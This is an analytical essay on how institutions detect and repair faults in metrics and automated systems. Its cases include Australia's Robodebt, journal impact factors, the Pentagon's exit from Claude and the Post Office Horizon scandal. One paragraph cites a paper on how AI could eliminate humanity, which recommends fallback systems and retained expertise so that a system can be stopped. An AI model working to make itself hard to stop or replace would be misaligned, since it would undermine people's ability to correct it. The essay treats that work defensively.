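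Averaged income was a poor proxy for actual fortnightly income when people had irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and lived on benefits with no earnings for the other half. If the employer reported the whole year as the period of work, the system would attribute A$500 in undeclared earnings to every fortnight on benefits. In 2014, the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts based on averages differed from the manually calculated amount, according to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

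In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The wider package was projected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

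A compliance officer raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016. That September, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By December, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister that month to explain what was wrong with averaging. The press also reported a young man's suicide. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

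People had diagnosed the drift before it started and noticed it within weeks. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. Instead, the minister made smaller changes. The department improved the online process, added a manual step before averaging, suspended averaging for some unfinished reviews until August and renamed the programme. Anyone counting reforms would have recorded several successes that year, even though the department still treated averages as proof of debt.

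### Why the checks on Robodebt failed

Australians can challenge a benefits decision before a tribunal, and in 2016 some tribunal members began setting aside debts based on averaged income. On 8 March 2017, the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's order in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and an appeal would have made them public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains.

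The head of the department's appeals branch had not read the March ruling. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person, though reading them all may still have been impractical alongside other work. But the department had prepared summaries of the cases about the online system, including the March ruling.

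The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in early 2017 and reported in April that the system produced accurate debts from the available information. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. During the investigation, officials had at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the ombudsman and then sent it with a false explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It reached the same conclusion about an official who had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, and it cleared the four other people whom the royal commission had referred to it.

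On 14 August 2018, an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit this use of averaging. Nobody asked the firm to complete it. In 2019 two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first person's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for advice. In September he confirmed that averages alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis. In May 2020 it promised refunds, which came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, and it wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

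The repair time depends on which warning starts the clock and which decision stops it.

| First credible report | Until the government stopped relying on averages alone (November 2019) | Until it promised refunds (May 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, late 2014 | about 5 years | about 5½ years |
| Compliance officer's concerns, early 2016 | nearly 4 years | over 4 years |
| Welfare council's letter, December 2016 | 35 months | 41 months |
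| Tribunal ruling, March 2017 | 32 months | 38 months |

December 2016 is probably the fairest date from which to measure the repair time, because the 2014 advice concerned a plan that nobody had yet carried out. Starting at the first credible report of a fault, rather than the first conclusive one, prevents an institution from shortening its measured repair time by refusing to find out whether the fault is real. A defender of the scheme could argue that the matter was open until the Solicitor-General settled it, since a government lawyer advised in January 2017 that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. Measured from that later date, the repair took about two months. But the commission found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. The government also repeatedly avoided public rulings that would have settled the matter sooner.

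An auditor could have had a warning about Robodebt by March 2018, without waiting until 2019. By then, a year had passed since the tribunal ruling, and the department had neither appealed nor changed its practice. But Robodebt, like Argentina's price index, is a single notorious case, so it can't show how often such a warning would be false.

Crikey, an Australian news site, reports that a previous prime minister had already disbanded the Administrative Review Council, which monitored how administrative law was working and advised the attorney-general. Crikey argues that the council could have warned about the tribunal's rulings. This is plausible, but ministers ignored many other warnings.

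### Whether Australia has repaired the process

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, several of which would speed up the repair of the next fault. It recommends that departments tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also recommends that departments that receive draft legal advice complete it within three months or record why they have not, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

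According to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the Department of Human Services, the government accepted all 56 recommendations (by the government's count) in November 2023, some only in principle. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission stated that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the ombudsman. The Commission considered these sufficient to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct.

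That is evidence that the rules have changed, but it is harder to know whether officials behave differently until another tribunal member rules against a large programme. The number of months between that ruling and an appeal or a change of practice would be a much better test than the number of recommendations the government has completed. The royal commissioner also had doubts, and wrote that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

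### Research assessment

The obvious repair for Robodebt was to stop averaging. Universities face a harder problem with the journal impact factor, the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year. Hiring and grant committees use it as a proxy for the quality of a particular article or scientist. But if one article in a journal has 91 citations and nine others have one each, the average is 10, which is far from the count for any of them.

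The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which scientists drew up in 2012, recommends that institutions stop using impact factors in decisions about funding, hiring and promotion. More than 20,000 people and organisations in 153 countries have signed it, according to the American Society for Cell Biology's *Evolving DORA*. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, which began in Europe in 2022, goes further by asking its members to publish plans for changing how they judge researchers.

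Signatures and plans are easy to count, but an institution that wanted only to look reformed would produce them too. A 2019 study cited in the ASCB article found that 40% of research-intensive institutions in the United States and Canada mentioned the impact factor in their review, promotion and tenure documents. This shows a gap between the declaration and practice, but not its exact size, because some documents may mention the impact factor to warn against it, and committees can use it even when no document mentions it.

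In a newer survey, researchers at the publisher PLOS questioned almost 500 biologists who had recently served on grant, hiring or promotion committees. Times Higher Education's *Journal impact factors still exert ‘undue influence’* (2026) reports that 57% normally used the journal's reputation, the laboratory's reputation or the impact factor to judge whether research was credible. The journal's reputation was the most common, at 48%, and only 19% used the impact factor itself.

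The 19% and the earlier 40% do not show that the reform is working, because they measure different things and neither separates signatories from other institutions. The survey also suggests that committees may have replaced the impact factor with a journal's reputation, a vaguer proxy that probably favours many of the same journals. Without an earlier survey that asked the same questions, nobody can tell whether this has happened or whether committees always relied more on reputation.

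After the journal eLife gave up its impact factor, more than 100 institutions and funders confirmed that they still count its papers in hiring, promotion and funding decisions, according to UKSG's *Over 100 institutions and funders confirm recognition of eLife papers* (2025). This is a sign of real change, but eLife collected the confirmations itself, and a university can accept its papers in principle while hiring committees still prefer applicants who published elsewhere. A more direct test would give committee members identical research under different journal names and compare their scores. If the scores still depended on the journal name, the fault would remain, even at universities that had given eLife their confirmation.

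Counting from 2012, this fault has been open for about 14 years, roughly five times as long as the Australian government's. That ratio doesn't measure their relative ability to correct proxy drift, because long repair times can reflect a hard problem as well as a weak institution. Fewer than half of the biologists in the PLOS survey were satisfied with the measures available to them, and Iain Hrynaszkiewicz, a co-author of the survey, called the use of impact factors understandable given the lack of alternatives. Committees with hundreds of applications cannot read every paper closely. Repair times should therefore be compared between similar faults at different dates.

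### Complaint handling in the US government

No country publishes repair times for faults in its institutions. The closest regularly published figure in the United States may be the complaint-handling score in the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a survey that asks randomly chosen people about their dealings with federal agencies. ACSI (2025) reported that the score rose from 51 out of 100 in 2021 to 70 in 2025, although the share of people who complained also grew, from 15.3% to 26.8%.

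In 2026 the score for how agencies handle complaints fell 5 points, to 65. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reported the result on its release in October. Only people who have complained can give this rating, which would be roughly 1,850 people in 2025 and 2,100 in 2026. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the margin of error on the change is about 2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

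The number of complaints stayed about the same, so a rise in complaints is unlikely to have caused the fall. The index's researchers attribute it to a reduced capacity to resolve complaints. The most likely reason is the staff cuts of 2025. The Small Business Administration, which lost around 43% of its staff and was restructured, had the steepest fall in overall satisfaction, 9%. Forrester's *US Federal Government Customer Experience Suffers Its First-Ever Significant Decline* (2026), based on a separate survey, also reports that the average score for federal agencies fell from 61.9 to 59.4, the lowest since 2018.

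Other causes could have contributed, since the survey year included the long shutdown of autumn 2025 and many agencies were reorganising while they lost staff. The State Department's overall score rose by 3%, which the researchers credit to a new online passport renewal that takes about 10 minutes instead of 40. Better technology can make up for some losses, at least for a simple service. Comparing complaint-handling scores between agencies that lost many staff and those that lost few would show more clearly how much the cuts mattered.

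The score is also still well above its 2021 level, so it is too early to treat one bad year as a lasting decline. It measures how people felt about the handling of their own complaints, not whether the agency removed the cause. The officials who ran Robodebt followed the tribunal's instructions in individual cases for more than two years, and some of the people who brought those cases may have been satisfied. To measure repair time, an agency would have to group complaints by cause and record how long each cause kept producing new ones.

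## The rising cost of leaving an automated system

The Australian government could end Robodebt by ceasing to raise debts, because ordinary benefit payments did not depend on the scheme. Leaving a system is harder for an agency that uses it for its main work. A benefits agency that decides claims with an automated system, for example, could not switch it off without finding another way to decide them.

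Exit cost is the expense and disruption of leaving a system, apart from the loss of its benefits. The definition leaves out lost benefits because they make even a good system hard to give up. A city that stopped using electricity would suffer terribly, but mainly because electricity is so useful. Its suffering wouldn't show that it had lost the ability to correct its mistakes. The warning sign is an exit cost that rises while the system's benefits stay the same.

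Suppose the agency's system saves 10 million in wages every year. Without it, the agency would need 400 caseworkers who can decide claims by hand. In the first year it still has 300, so leaving the system would mean recruiting and training 100 more at 60,000 each, for a total of 6 million. Ten years later only 150 remain. Leaving would now mean recruiting and training 250 people for 15 million, even though the system is no better than it was.

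Let *H* be the yearly harm from drift, *B* the yearly benefit of the system and *X* the exit cost. Leaving pays for itself within *T* years if

(*H* − *B*) × *T* > *X*

Suppose an automated system saves 10 million a year but drift does 13 million of harm. Leaving the system then gains 3 million a year, which repays an exit cost of 6 million in two years and one of 15 million in five. A minister who faces an election in three years might well leave in the first case and keep the system in the second.

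The total bill for leaving can be misleading on its own because it combines the exit cost with the savings lost in the first year. The agency would lose 10 million in savings whenever it left, but the exit cost rises from 6 to 15 million over the decade, so the total rises from 16 to 25 million. The total would also reach 25 million if the exit cost stayed at 6 million and the system improved until it saved 19 million a year, which would be good news.

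### Four parts of exit cost

Training caseworkers is only one part of the cost of leaving. The full list has four:

- rebuilding staff and skills
- moving data and processes, including any penalty for ending a contract early
- losses during the change, such as claims that wait or go wrong while new staff learn
- the penalty for leaving alone while competitors stay

The last of these is easy to confuse with a lost benefit. Suppose ten insurers adopt a system that saves each of them 10 million a year, and competition forces them to pass the whole saving on to customers. Each insurer then earns the same profit as before. An insurer that goes back to human staff pays 10 million a year more than its rivals and can't raise its prices, so it loses money by giving up a system that had stopped adding to its profit. If all ten left together, customers would pay more, but no insurer would lose customers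 to the others. This is why, as Clarke points out, competition penalizes whoever gives up AI first. A regulator can remove much of the penalty by making every firm leave at once, unless foreign competitors stay.

A high exit cost does less harm if the agency can repair the system, as YouTube did with its recommendation algorithm. But it still weakens the agency's bargaining position, because a supplier who knows the agency can't leave can charge a lot for the repair.

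In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe an organisation that has the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no workable alternative to it. They argue that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures would make the system easier to stop. Their argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but an auditor could check for each of these three safeguards.

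### Changing supplier or returning the work to people

The agency could leave its system by buying another one or by giving the work back to caseworkers. The costs can be very different. With invented figures, in millions, they might look like this after ten years:

| | Changing supplier | Returning the work to people |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding staff and skills | 0 | 15 |
| Moving data and processes | 4 | 4 |
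| Losses during the change | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 25 |

A law that halved the cost of moving data and processes would cut the cost of changing supplier by a third, from 6 to 4 million, but the cost of returning the work to people by only 8%, from 25 to 23 million. Switching suppliers can therefore be easy while returning to human work remains unaffordable. Easy switching may also make that return harder, since an agency that can always find another supplier has less reason to keep its caseworkers.

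Changing supplier is enough when the fault lies in one company's software, but it doesn't help if every supplier builds its system to raise the ten-day share or trains it on the old system's decisions.

Most of the available information is about changing suppliers, and the best of it concerns cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Some providers charge customers to take their data elsewhere. The EU's Data Act, a law on access to data that has applied since 12 September 2025, bans these fees and other switching charges from 12 January 2027 (Langer 2026, *EU Data Act*).

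Data transfer fees may already be a small part of the cost of leaving for many cloud customers. Amazon gives customers 100 gigabytes of free transfers a month and has confirmed that most of them pay nothing, according to the news site TechRound. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says Microsoft keeps its fees "at cost". The authority's inquiry into the cloud market, which ended in July 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. That low rate could mean that customers are trapped or content, so it can't measure the cost of leaving by itself.

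Other charges could remain despite the ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that the EU has not settled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early, or which switching charges will remain legal. If the benefits agency had to pay for the remaining six years of a contract, leaving would be expensive even with free data transfer.

The European Commission also wants to loosen the rules. In November 2025 it proposed exempting custom-made services from most of the switching obligations if the contract dates from before 12 September 2025. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, explains that bringing such contracts into line could require costly renegotiation. The removal of switching charges would still apply to these contracts. The proposal also includes exemptions for smaller companies. Governments and the European Parliament were still arguing over it in mid-2026, according to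 Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). A system that decides benefits claims is likely to be custom-made, so the agencies with the most to lose from a bad system could be among those with the weakest right to leave it.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further than the Data Act by requiring banks, insurers and other financial firms, since January 2025, to keep and test exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. But a firm's plan can be to move to another provider, so a regulator who wanted to know whether a bank's staff could assess loans by hand would have to ask separately.

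### The Pentagon's exit from Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to leave an AI supplier at short notice. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was then the only one publicly known to run on the department's classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. In March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders had 180 days to remove the company's technology. The department would consider exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

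People disagreed about how hard it would be for the Pentagon to replace Claude. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the military's networks, told *Scientific American* that removing one model and installing another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). According to the article, the slow part would be rewiring everything the Pentagon had built around Claude and retraining the people who relied on it. Users inside the Pentagon thought replacing it could take up to 18 months (Capacity, 2026).

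On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told journalists that about 90% of the work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. The exit took at most about eight months, less than half the users' longest estimate. People who depend on a system may overestimate how hard it would be to leave, so a survey of them could raise a false alarm.

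Michael had also led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the exit as a success, and his 90% figure doesn't measure money spent or errors made. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She described the military's Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than a system that acts on its own. The benefits agency's system makes the decisions itself, so replacing it would probably be harder.

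The department moved the work to models from other companies, including OpenAI and xAI, so its exit shows roughly how long it takes to change supplier, but not whether analysts could have done the work unaided. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude because it did not depend on any one supplier, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Keeping several suppliers protects well against losing one of them but poorly against a fault that all the models share, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki want a fallback to be independent of the failure it guards against.

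### What outages measure

An outage forces people to do without a system, and researchers can record what happens. Outages are especially informative when one fault hits many organisations at once, because researchers can compare how each one copes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than two hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Most US airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes.

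Hospitals have returned to paper after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money. The health policy researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that US hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Patients already in hospital when the attack began became more likely to die. These losses are partly due to surprise, because a hospital that chose to leave its computer system would copy the patients' records first.

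The losses from an outage include both the exit cost and the benefit that users miss while the system is down, and only a long outage would allow someone to separate the two. Suppose a hospital working on paper during an outage treats 60% of its usual number of patients in the first week, improves as staff adjust, and levels off at 85%. The lasting 15% shortfall is the lost benefit. The additional shortfall in the early weeks is part of the exit cost because it occurs during the change.

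Most AI outages are much shorter. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services in 2025 and 2026. Wu compared the AI outages with the activity of 8,997 accounts involved in automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum records each new trading program and every trade, so Wu could study software development and trading separately.

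The table shows how many accounts released a new trading program around an eight-hour outage, compared with the usual number.

| | Releases compared with normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49% to 92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57% to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51% to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90% to 169% |

Over the four days, releases fell by about 15%. Wu attributes the second dip to programs that were at an earlier stage when the outage began, and the rise on the last day to delayed work being finished, though that rise could be due to chance. Trading continued as usual, because programs already running do not need an AI service to trade.

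The drop was about the same in 2025 and 2026. This is no evidence that these developers became more dependent on AI, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the study could have missed a moderate increase. The blockchain doesn't show who switched to another AI service during an outage. Wu therefore measured the loss that remained after any switching, and developers with no second supplier might have lost more.

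Earlier evidence showed less dependence. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research on Italian software developers when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Their output did not change significantly overall, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), and less experienced developers did slightly better. The contrast with the one-third drop in 2025 may not reflect rising dependence, because the two results concern different people, tools and measures of output. Repeating the same measurement at every outage would give a much better trend.

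Using a system can also make people better at working without it, and so make it easier to leave. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down for a short time, they kept their faster pace, presumably because they had learned from it.

### Switching a system off on purpose

An organisation can test how well it copes without an automated system before an outage happens. Netflix has long used a program that randomly shuts down some of its servers during working hours, so that engineers build services that survive the loss. This tests whether other machines can take over. Many hospitals hold drills in which staff work on paper, which is closer to what the benefits agency would need.

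Suppose the agency has 40 offices and normally decides 10,000 claims a week. In an annual drill, an outside body switches off the system in four randomly chosen offices for two weeks, and caseworkers there decide claims by hand. If those offices decide 45% fewer claims than the other 36, a national shutdown would add about 4,500 claims to the backlog every week. If the shortfall grows from 45% to 60% over several drills while the system's own performance hardly changes, leaving the system has become harder. With only four offices in each drill, a small change between two drills could easily be due to chance.

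The agency could also let the system keep deciding the same claims in the background, without showing the caseworkers its answers. Comparing the two sets of decisions would test both the system and the staff. Someone reviewing the claims that the caseworkers approved but the system rejected on the ninth day would find the missing-document rule.

Drills make real claimants wait longer. The agency can limit this by switching the system back on for anyone who would otherwise wait more than, say, three extra days. Managers may also send their best caseworkers to the chosen offices to look prepared. Doing so is harder if they learn of the choice only that morning.

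A two-week drill without the system will probably cost less per week than leaving for good. Staff can postpone training and complicated claims until the system returns, much as the Ethereum developers seem to have caught up within days. A drill also leaves out contract penalties and the cost of recruiting people the agency doesn't have. But the first days of any change are usually the worst, and a permanent exit would give people time to improve. A drill is more reliable for comparing years than for predicting the full cost of leaving.

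### How far AI makes leaving cheaper

Owners used to get stuck with their software because rewriting it took so long. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites estimated at nine months typically take 18 months or more. The old program keeps gaining features during the rewrite, and the team has to rebuild those too.

In May 2026 one engineer used AI to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved the program's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Some copies translated the code, and at least two others reviewed each change and looked for reasons it was wrong. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three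 engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have improved anything else.

Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so he has an interest in the comparison behind his estimate of a year. The result is easier to check. The programmer Simon Willison found traces of the Rust version inside Claude Code, a widely used programming tool, and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Willison also quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who took the port as evidence that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not.

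The port relied on an existing test suite with more than a million checks of Bun's behavior. The tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could show whether the new version behaved like the old one. Even so, Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one case, a check in the Zig code also performed a necessary step. Rust removes such checks from the finished program, so the step was lost too. The port also copied at least one old error from the Zig code.

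Engineers can use a test suite of this sort to check whether the new program matches the old one, which is what Bun's users wanted. Matching the old system is the problem for the benefits agency, because a new system that had to reproduce past decisions would inherit the missing-document rule. An AI tutor trained on those decisions would inherit it too.

AI tools should reduce the cost of moving data and processes more than any other exit cost. If they cut that cost by 90%, from 4 million to 0.4 million, the agency would pay 60% less to change supplier but only 14% less to return the work to people, because most of the cost of returning it is for staff. Faster software work would also leave less time for things to go wrong during a change. But even if AI tutors shortened the training, the agency would still have to pay new caseworkers while they learned.

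The penalty for being the only insurer to leave could grow. If AI makes the insurers' systems cheaper every year, an insurer that goes back to human staff falls further behind on price, even if moving its data costs little.

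## Disputes settled only by the metric

Even a ministry that is able to abandon a bad system first has to find out that the system is bad. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds a hearing on whether the benefits agency is failing its claimants. The agency reports that it closed 94% of claims within ten days. A charity offers a survey of eligible households, many of which have waited months for their money. The committee may read the survey and reject it because the sample was poor. But if the committee's rules allow only official performance data as evidence, the charity cannot win the dispute, however long the claimants have waited.

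A hearing under such rules is a metric-only dispute, meaning that no evidence admitted in it could show the metric to be wrong while the score is good. The charity's defeat alone doesn't show this, because the ten-day share might be a good guide and the survey a bad one. The test is whether a better survey could have changed the result.

### Election counts and agreed standards

If a count isn't a proxy for anything else, a dispute that only the count can settle is not a warning sign. The winner of an election is by law the candidate with the most valid votes, so evidence that the loser would have governed better has no bearing on who won. The score decides the winner of a football match in the same way.

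Voting machines can miscount. Where voters mark paper ballots, officials can recount them by hand and correct the machine's total. Some electronic voting machines keep no paper record, so a candidate who suspects a fault can only ask for the machine's total again. The dispute is then settled only by the metric, even though votes are exactly what an election is meant to count.

Agreed standards are also mostly harmless. Two strangers trading grain can agree in advance to use the weight shown on a certified scale, which avoids an argument and protects whichever of them is worse at arguing. The buyer can't reject the reading just because the sacks felt light, but an inspector can test the scale with a known weight and condemn it if it reads wrong.

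### Why institutions bind themselves to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter examines why officials give up their own discretion. He argues that much of the pressure to use numbers in government came from distrustful outsiders rather than from the success of numbers in science. Officials under suspicion adopt strict rules of calculation to protect themselves from charges of bias, while those in secure positions can keep using their judgement.

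Porter's best-known comparison is between American and French engineers. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams against railways, power companies and rival agencies, and over several decades it made its cost-benefit calculations more uniform and detailed. French state engineers were at least as good at economics, but they belonged to a respected elite and kept more discretion. If Porter is right, disputes settled only by the metric should become more common as trust in institutions falls. A distrusted agency may also find it hardest to admit other evidence, because every exception looks like a favour to somebody.

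The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more interested in what happens to people who live with a metric for a long time. In what he calls *value capture*, someone with rich and subtle values meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts basing their decisions on the number instead. This has happened to the owner of the step counter if a sore knee no longer seems to be a reason to walk less. Nguyen's book *The Score* came out in January 2026. According to the University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026), universities plan around grades, graduation rates and job placement, which often seem to miss the most important part of education. Kirkus Reviews' *The Score* describes how the book opens by comparing rock climbing, where a friend advises Nguyen to savour the movement, with academic publishing and its scores for journal prestige.

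Value capture would make disputes settled only by the metric harder to find, because people who have adopted the metric as their goal have nothing to dispute. An official who sincerely believes that closing claims quickly is good service will not commission a survey to check. But Nguyen's argument is philosophical and does not establish how many people have adopted a given metric as their goal.

There is a good case for letting metrics bind people. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared expert judgement with a mechanical rule, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Rules can also restrain favouritism. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district where children had entered the gifted programme mainly when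 a parent or teacher referred them. When the district began to test every child, without lowering the standard, the share of disadvantaged pupils who entered the programme rose by 180%, because parents and teachers had been overlooking many children who qualified.

This argument justifies letting the test decide who enters the programme, but it does not justify making the test immune from challenge. A researcher can still follow the children for ten years to see whether it picks those who benefit. There is some tension here, because if every rejected family could reopen the question of whether the test is any good, confident parents would win exceptions and the favouritism would return. The district could avoid this by hearing general complaints about the test separately and applying any change to everybody. But a person who says the metric is wrong about them needs a hearing in their own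 case, as a scandal at the British Post Office showed.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters, who are usually self-employed, run local post office branches in Britain. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference.

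A software error could create a shortfall when no money was missing. Suppose a branch has £6,000 and receives a delivery of £2,000, which Horizon records twice. The branch holds £8,000, Horizon shows £10,000, and the subpostmaster appears to owe £2,000. To continue trading into the next accounting period, subpostmasters had to accept the figure on the screen. Horizon had no option for disputing it, so they had to ring a helpline to do that.

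Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he defended himself without a lawyer. In 2007 the judge decided that Horizon had been working properly and that the shortfall was real. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 and went bankrupt.

When Seema Misra stood trial for theft in 2010, she blamed Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Weeks earlier, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a Horizon bug that affected around 60 branches, and had noted their concern that branches could use it to blame Horizon for other shortfalls. The defence did not learn of this. The jury convicted Misra of stealing £74,609, and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer then wrote to colleagues that the prosecution had defeated an attack on Horizon and might deter other defendants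 from making the same argument. The Post Office was now using a conviction that rested on Horizon's figures as evidence that those figures were sound.

The Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. In total, the Post Office and other bodies wrongly prosecuted about 1,000 people.

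English courts would have admitted evidence that Horizon was faulty, and a defendant who had it might well have won, so under the formal rules these trials were not metric-only disputes. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and technical records that made up this evidence, and a subpostmaster saw only the screen. The test for a metric-only dispute therefore has to cover what evidence people can obtain as well as what the rules admit.

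The position changed when 555 subpostmasters sued together and could pay for lawyers and a computer expert. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser held that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts from elsewhere without the subpostmaster knowing. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* cites his conclusion that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls that the Post Office had attributed to theft or fraud.

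In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that Post Office managers should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The inquiry also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion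 to more than 14,000 people by the end of September 2026.

### The presumption that computers work

The Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 would have required it to. Under that section, a party could use a computer's records as evidence only if it showed that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the records inaccurate.

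In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, concluded that section 69 served no useful purpose. Mason explains in *Evidence from computers* that it recommended returning to an older rule, under which courts presume mechanical instruments were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission did not expect this to burden defendants much. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, believes it was wrong to think that operators can usually see computer errors and that they have usually caused them. The Post Office had supported the change, according to Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an ‘outcome’ of Post Office scandal*.

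The presumption is rebuttable. *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, from the Expert Witness Institute, a British professional body, sets out that if a defendant shows the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. The subpostmasters' difficulty was in showing that the software may have been faulty.

A computer system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence in the cases that reach a court. Suppose that in one year theft causes a shortfall at 10 of 10,000 branches, and a bug creates a false shortfall at another 5. The system is right about 99.95% of branches. But prosecutors look only at the 15 branches with a shortfall, and a third of those subpostmasters are innocent.

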